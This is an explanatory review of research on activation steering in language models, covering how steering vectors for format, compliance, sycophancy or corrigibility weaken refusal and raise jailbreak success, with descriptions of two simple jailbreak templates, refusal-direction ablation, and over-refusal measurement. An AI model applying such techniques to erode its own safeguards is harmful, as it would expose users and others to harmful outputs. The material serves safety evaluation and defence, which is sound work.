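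The task was to make a model express a given concept in its answers. GPT-4o mini scored how clearly each answer did so, from 0 to 2. For each side effect, the researchers subtracted the steered model's score from the unsteered model's, put these losses on a common scale, and averaged 11 of them with equal weight. For methods with adjustable strength, they repeated the measurements at several strengths to plot effect against side effects.

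No activation method achieved a stronger effect than the better of the two prompting methods without also causing more side effects. This held for both models. A-PSR, which learns how strongly to steer each token, raised the concept score of the larger model by 1.30 points, at the cost of an average loss of 0.12 on the common scale. On an older measure it had outperformed prompting. That measure combines the concept score $C$, the relevance of the answer $I$ and its fluency $F$:

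$$O = \frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

An answer that scores 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, and an answer that scores zero on any of the three gets zero. The formula penalises gibberish but does not measure lost knowledge, bias or weaker safety, so a method can score well while damaging the model in these ways.

Some activation methods produced stronger effects than prompting, and a user who needed such an effect might accept the extra side effects. Prompting's higher ranking also depends on giving all 11 losses equal weight. More importantly for refusal and backdoors, SteerScope tests whether a method can introduce a concept, and its 23 methods do not include directional ablation. A defender also can't necessarily remove a backdoor by prompting the model to ignore it.

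The researchers built the steering methods with English examples, and testing them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish revealed damage that was harder to see in English. On the 2B model, steering with a difference-in-means vector raised the concept score by about 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, so by that measure alone it transferred almost perfectly. But the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 points in English to 0.58 in the other languages on the two-point scale, and the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61.

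### Can researchers predict side effects?

A fixed set of metrics can miss the behaviour that steering changes most. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, August 2026) measured how steering affected 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, initiative and the detection of harmful intent, in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of these behaviours responded reliably to their own steering directions.

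For each of these directions, the researchers generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths, with four samples at each strength. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4. They then fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt. The slope of the line for behaviour $j$ while steering behaviour $i$ is

$$\beta_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{\alpha,\sigma}(\alpha-\bar\alpha)\,s_j(\alpha,\sigma)}{\sum_{\alpha,\sigma}(\alpha-\bar\alpha)^2}$$

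where $\alpha$ is the strength, $\bar\alpha$ its average, $\sigma$ the sample and $s_j$ the score. A positive slope means that steering behaviour $i$ also strengthens behaviour $j$.

After correction for the thousands of comparisons, 33% to 50% of the pairs showed significant side effects. A typical steering direction affected 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of strengths. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, which shows that the side effects come from the particular directions rather than from disturbing the model in an arbitrary way.

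The effects often depended on which behaviour in a pair was steered. In the smallest Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

This undermines the common practice of comparing two steering vectors by cosine similarity and assuming that dissimilar ones don't interfere. Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so it can't predict a positive effect one way and a negative effect the other. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

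Their own forecast follows the steering vector through part of the network. From unsteered text, they learn a map $A$ that estimates how a change at one layer affects a later layer, and a probe $w_j$ that reads behaviour $j$ from the activations there. In simplified form, the predicted effect of steering along $v_i$ is

$$w_j^{\mathsf T}A\,v_i$$

This quantity can have a different sign in each direction. Let the two steering vectors be $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$, let each probe equal its own behaviour's vector, and let

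$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The map turns the first vector into $(1,\ 1)$, so steering the first behaviour raises the second by 1. It turns the second vector into $(-1,\ 1)$, so steering the second behaviour lowers the first by 1. The vectors have a cosine similarity of zero, which would wrongly suggest that steering either behaviour leaves the other unchanged.

For the side effects that the method flagged as important, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become stronger or weaker in 68% to 78% of cases. That is accurate enough to help researchers decide which behaviours to test first, but they would still have to run the tests. The study used activation addition, and the predictions might be less accurate for ablation, which changes each activation by a different amount.

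### What a sound test needs

Ablation experiments also need random directions as a control, as another part of the study by Nguyen and colleagues shows. They forced models to begin harmful answers, then asked the models whether they had meant to say that. They measured the gap between how often a model said it had meant its ordinary answers and how often it said it had meant the forced ones. In Qwen3 14B, removing the refusal direction shrank this gap from 41.8 points to 0.5, but removing random directions had much the same effect, with an average gap of −3.1 points over ten directions. The drop therefore does not show that recognising a forced answer depends on refusal. In Gemma 3 27B, the gap fell from 13.1 to 2.4 points after removing the refusal direction but averaged 17.6 points after removing a random one, so the drop in that model seems specific to the refusal direction.

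Researchers also need to let the model write freely, because short benchmark answers leave little room for its writing to go wrong. Herbster and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty or compassion in conversations of five or ten turns, while its system prompt told it to behave badly. They compared adding the same vector to every token with two methods that changed only tokens whose activations fell on the wrong side of a threshold. All three restored the intended behaviour. Adding the vector to every token made the model repeat itself most, and in the ten-turn conversations it also made the model less coherent as the conversation went on. Unsteered models also repeat themselves more as a conversation gets longer, so the researchers had to measure repetition in unsteered conversations for comparison.

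Their results also show why a fluency score can't replace tests of ability. At the steering strengths the team chose, the uniformly steered model still gave coherent single answers, but it scored lower on MMLU and on two tests of answer quality, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

Long reasoning needs a separate test because small errors accumulate. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and one wrong step spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves the problem with probability $0.99^{50}\approx 0.61$. If an edit lowers its accuracy per step to 98%, the probability drops to $0.98^{50}\approx 0.36$. A test that allows only a four-token answer would barely show the change. This may partly explain why ablation hurt reasoning models on harmless reasoning tasks, although its effect on MMLU is usually small.

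A test of over-refusal should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model may refuse these even if it answers everyday questions normally. After a backdoor repair, such a test can show that the edit has strengthened refusal in general. The measured rate also depends on the scorer. A phrase search that recognises only 36% of refusals would give an over-refusal rate of 3.6% when the true rate is 10%.

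## Does steering for other purposes weaken refusal?

A company might steer its chat model to write in a certain format, be more honest, or stop declining harmless requests. This can also change how the model handles harmful requests, even if the company doesn't intend it to. In several experiments, steering made models much more likely to give harmful answers but barely changed their scores on knowledge tests.

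Steering often affects behaviour that seems unrelated to its target. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with two to eight billion weights on nine aspects of safety. Steering against hallucination (making up false statements) shifted political views by as much as 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. Removing refusal changed the models' judgements on everyday moral questions by up to 26%.

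### Harmful answers from harmless data

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested steering vectors that a developer might build using only harmless data. One vector made models more compliant. The researchers computed it from 100 everyday instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. Another made models write in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. They computed this one from prompts with and without a request for JSON. The attacker could only send prompts and had no access to the steering.

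Both vectors worked as intended. In Gemma 7B, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. But on 400 direct requests from HarmBench, the compliance vector raised the attack success rate from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3 8B, and the JSON vector raised it from zero to 11.5% in Llama-2 7B. The JSON result is more surprising because a data format has nothing to do with safety.

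Steering still weakened refusal when an automated attack rewrote the requests. The attack succeeded 77% of the time on the unsteered Llama-2 7B, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often after steering, but the researchers tried them on only 50 requests. One of these increases, from 10% to 14% with the JSON vector, amounts to two requests and could easily be due to chance.

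Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the models' predictions most at the first few tokens of the answer. Because models tend to continue as they began, one that starts with a curly bracket instead of an apology is less likely to refuse. Zhang and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in reasoning models.

How a developer obtains the vector also matters. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that vectors computed by subtracting a base model's activations from a fine-tuned version's can cause bad behaviour across unrelated tasks.

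### Nine behaviours in six models

It is hard to guess from a vector's purpose whether it will weaken refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues computed difference-in-means vectors for nine behaviours: sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user), openness, hallucination, self-awareness, survival instinct, acceptance of correction, preference for immediate reward, coordination with other AI systems, and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They steered Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights.

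Each steered model was tested on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, both as written and with two simple jailbreaks. One jailbreak is an instruction to begin with a sentence of agreement, and the other is an instruction not to use typical refusal wording.

Without a jailbreak, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak, increases often exceeded 30 points, and the largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. Qwen 14B complied with 4% of the plain requests before steering, but with 80% when the researchers combined a jailbreak with steering towards self-awareness. The paper's opening figure gives 42% for the same steering without a jailbreak, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results, where steering without a jailbreak changed this model's rate by an average of 3.3 points.

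Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made the models easier to jailbreak. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder to jailbreak. Subtracting a steering vector roughly reversed its effect, so a developer who subtracted the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights to make a model more tolerant would probably weaken its refusal too.

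The researchers tested general utility on MMLU and TriviaQA for three of the nine behaviours. They describe the changes as typically below 5%, and the largest change was below five points in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The two exceptions were on MMLU, where Llama-2 fell by up to 8.5 points and Qwen 7B rose by up to 12.3. Steering is unlikely to have added to Qwen's knowledge, so the rise suggests that something else, such as answer format, affected its score.

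Some of the unchanged scores are also poor evidence that steering was harmless. Gemma scored 22.0% on MMLU in every condition, slightly below chance, so the test could hardly show a loss of ability. All four Qwen models kept the same TriviaQA score under every vector and strength, although their MMLU scores changed. That would be odd if steering was active during the TriviaQA test.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

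Li and colleagues explain the changes in refusal by geometry. If a steering vector $v$ has some component along the refusal direction $\hat r$, then adding $m$ times the vector also changes how much refusal the residual stream contains:

$$\hat r\cdot(h+mv)=\hat r\cdot h+m\,(\hat r\cdot v)$$

If $\hat r=(0.6,\ 0.8)$ again and the steering vector is $(2,\ -2)$, their dot product is $1.2-1.6=-0.4$. Each unit of steering strength therefore lowers the refusal component by 0.4, whatever the developer wanted the vector to do.

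To test this account, the researchers compared each vector's effect on the attack success rate with its cosine similarity to the refusal direction. With the jailbreak that asks for a sentence of agreement, similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. It explained almost nothing in the smallest, Qwen 3B, although the relationship appeared there in the other two settings.

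The fitted line was steepest in the largest model, Qwen 32B, where a 0.1 decrease in cosine similarity was associated with about 19 more points of attack success per unit of steering strength, compared with fewer than four in Llama-2 7B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. But cosine similarity doesn't account for vector length, and a longer vector moves the activations further along $\hat r$ at the same similarity. The slopes are therefore comparable only if the vectors have similar effective lengths in all the models.

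The researchers then removed the overlap from each vector before adding it, using the same subtraction as directional ablation. In the example, this gives $(2,\ -2)+0.4\times(0.6,\ 0.8)=(2.24,\ -1.68)$, whose dot product with $\hat r$ is zero. Removing the overlap shrank the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25% in five models and by 11% in Qwen 3B, so the overlap did not cause the whole effect. In Qwen 14B with the agreement jailbreak, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

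So the overlap causes part of the problem, but most of the effect comes from something else. Li and colleagues suggest that later layers may recreate a change along the refusal direction, or that the vectors also overlap with other refusal directions. The second explanation fits what *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang and Miehling, 2026) found, that several distinct directions control safety refusals about equally well. It would also explain why similarity to a single direction predicts the effect so well even though removing that direction reduces the effect only a little, since a vector that opposes one refusal direction may tend to oppose the others too.

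Removing the overlap also weakens vectors that had made a model safer, since the average includes both increases and decreases in attack success.

### Steering against over-refusal

Developers who steer against over-refusal want to change some refusals and keep others, so they have to watch for side effects on refusal itself. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), studied whether such steering is specific, meaning that it changes only what the developer intended. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

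- General specificity: the model keeps its fluency and its performance on unrelated tasks.
- Control specificity: the model keeps behaviour closely related to the target. Here, it still refuses harmful requests.
- Robust specificity: the model keeps that related behaviour under unfamiliar conditions, such as a jailbreak.

They measured each as the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's. For robust specificity, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts, giving 2,500 tests per model. The table shows results for a difference-in-means vector. The researchers included refusals of harmful requests among the examples to steer towards, so that the vector would preserve them. "Safe" means that Llama Guard 2 did not classify the answer as harmful.

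| Model | Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests answered | MMLU | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on jailbroken requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 55% → 48% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 62% → 59% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 49% → 50% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

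Over-refusal fell in every model, and safety on plain harmful requests changed by at most eight points. Under jailbreaks, safety fell by 15 to 28 points. Four other steering methods also made every model easier to jailbreak. Goyal and Daumé report drops of 35% to 55% relative to the unsteered score for Llama 3.1 8B, or 19 to 30 points in absolute terms.

Leaving refusals of harmful requests out of the examples used to compute the vectors made little difference. A method that removes the part of the over-refusal direction shared with legitimate refusal did somewhat better. Its losses under jailbreaks were 25, 12, 9 and 10 points, in the table's order, each smaller than the corresponding loss in the table.

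Goyal and Daumé found that a jailbreak moves the activations of a harmful request towards those of harmless ones. Tests on plain requests can therefore miss damage that steering does to refusal. As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal exceeds 1, a plain harmful request produces a signal of 5, and a jailbroken one produces 1.5. Steering that lowers every signal by 1 leaves 4 and 0.5, so the model still refuses the plain request but now answers the jailbroken one. This would explain why Li and colleagues found much larger effects with jailbreaks than without.

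The researchers had also chosen the steering strength based on its results on plain harmful requests, as a careful developer might. That procedure can't detect a loss of refusal that appears only under attack. They note that developers could tune on jailbreaks instead, but the resulting protection might not extend to new ones.

### Leaving harmless prompts alone

These side effects arise partly because ordinary steering adds the same vector to every prompt. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, instead compute what to add from the activation itself. They were working on the reverse problem, which is how to make a model refuse jailbroken requests without affecting harmless ones. Their steering rule is

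$$h'=h+\lambda\,\Delta h,\qquad \Delta H_b=0$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength, $\Delta$ is a matrix, and the columns of $H_b$ are activations from harmless prompts. The second equation is the null-space constraint. It requires the matrix to turn every one of those activations into zero, so that steering leaves them unchanged.

To meet the constraint, the researchers find the directions in which harmless activations have almost no component and build a matrix $P$ that keeps only those directions. They then set $\Delta=\tilde\Delta P$ and choose $\tilde\Delta$ to minimise

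$$\lVert\tilde\Delta P H_m-R\rVert+\alpha\lVert\tilde\Delta P\rVert$$

The columns of $H_m$ are activations from malicious prompts, and every column of $R$ is the refusal vector $r$. The first term makes the rule add roughly $r$ to the activations from malicious prompts. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the matrix's entries small so that it doesn't fit the examples too closely.

With two numbers, suppose that harmless activations look like $(2,\ 0)$ and $(5,\ 0)$, that a typical malicious one is $(3,\ 2)$, and that $r=(1,\ 3)$. Harmless activations never use the second number, so the matrix can depend on that number alone:

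$$\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta\begin{pmatrix}5\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta\begin{pmatrix}3\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

The malicious prompt receives the whole refusal vector, and the harmless one receives nothing. A new harmless prompt at $(4,\ 0.2)$ would receive a tenth of the vector. Harmless prompts also receive small amounts of the vector in practice, because real harmless activations have at least a small component in every direction, and the researchers treat the smallest components as zero.

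The method was tested against seven existing jailbreaks. In the table, utility is the average score on four tests covering over-refusal, instruction following and two kinds of mathematics. "Fixed" means adding the refusal vector to every prompt.

| Model | Attacks blocked: unsteered | Fixed | AlphaSteer | Utility: unsteered | Fixed | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 67.1% | 29.1% | 67.3% |
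| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% | 100% | 97.3% | 77.6% | 19.7% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 2.4% | 62.4% |

AlphaSteer blocked nearly as many attacks as the fixed vector, with almost no loss of utility. The share of safe XSTest prompts that the models answered fell by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. With a rival method that steers only when a rule flags the prompt, all three models scored zero on both mathematics tests, apparently because the rule misclassified the problems as malicious prompts.

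These results also qualify Goyal and Daumé's explanation. If jailbroken requests looked the same as harmless ones inside the model, AlphaSteer would not have steered them. They must differ in directions that a two-dimensional plot doesn't show. The difference may be smaller for some attacks, which could be why, on Llama, AlphaSteer blocked only 63% of requests written in cipher.

Sheng and colleagues say they don't know whether the method works on reasoning models or larger ones. The method also doesn't directly stop a tone or format vector from weakening refusal. A developer could reverse the constraint so that steering leaves activations on harmful prompts unchanged, but the experiments here did not test that. Jailbreaks missing from the developer's sample might still get through.

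### Optimising a vector for both aims

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, a workshop paper from July, correct the steering vector itself. They start from an ordinary vector $v_A$ and adjust a copy $v$ to minimise

$$\mathcal L(v)=\lVert z_v(x_u)-z_{v_A}(x_u)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert z_v(x_h)-z_0(x_h)\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the activation at a later layer, and its subscript gives the vector added earlier, or 0 if none was added. The first term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless prompts $x_u$ close to its behaviour under the original vector, and the second keeps its behaviour on harmful prompts $x_h$ close to that of the unsteered model. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers hold the length of $v$ fixed because the optimisation could otherwise satisfy the second term by shrinking the vector.

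Unlike AlphaSteer, OPIUM adds the same vector to every prompt, so it can work only if later layers respond differently to that vector on harmful and harmless prompts. The optimisation takes minutes, and in the main experiments it used 32 prompts of each kind.

One of those experiments steered Qwen2.5 7B towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown. The original vector raised the attack success rate on 320 HarmBench requests from 28.7% to 45.0%, and removing its overlap with the refusal direction did not fully restore safety. With OPIUM, the rate was between 26.6% and 34.1%, depending on where in the network the researchers compared the activations. Their claim that OPIUM brings attack success below the unsteered level therefore holds only for some settings. Even the best result was only about two points below that level, while the unsteered model's rate differed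 by almost four points between the paper's two sets of experiments.

The results were better in Llama 3.1 8B, where OPIUM kept the rate below the unsteered model's 25.6% in every reported setting, for both corrigibility and survival instinct.

OPIUM was also used to make a refusal vector more selective, by matching the steered model on harmful prompts and the unsteered model on harmless ones.

| Model and steering | Harmless requests fully answered | ASR |
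|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OPIUM | 41.0% | 20.3% |

OPIUM reduced over-refusal but gave up about half of the refusal vector's safety gain in Llama and nearly three quarters of it in Qwen.

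These experiments tested only direct harmful requests. Given what Goyal and Daumé found, a vector that looks safe on direct requests may still make a model easier to jailbreak. Developers also have to rerun the optimisation for every new vector, and it may fail when the two aims conflict. For example, if a vector makes a model write in another language, matching the unsteered model on harmful prompts would make it refuse in English.

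### Testing refusal after every change

Developers who use either remedy still need to test the steered model. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing it before release, and again whenever a developer changes the vector, its strength or the layers where it acts. The developer should run the same harmful requests, including jailbreaks, with and without steering. Forecasts like those of Ong and colleagues can't replace this test.

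Tests on harmless prompts can make a steered model look better when it has become less safe. When Li and colleagues steered Qwen models towards self-awareness, the models refused fewer harmless requests but became easier to jailbreak.

Developers who combine several vectors need to test the combination as well as each vector. In the simplified example, the jailbroken request had a refusal signal of 1.5, and the model refused anything above 1. Two vectors that each lower the signal by 0.3 would pass separate tests, because the signal would still be 1.2. Together they would lower it to 0.9, and the model would answer the request.
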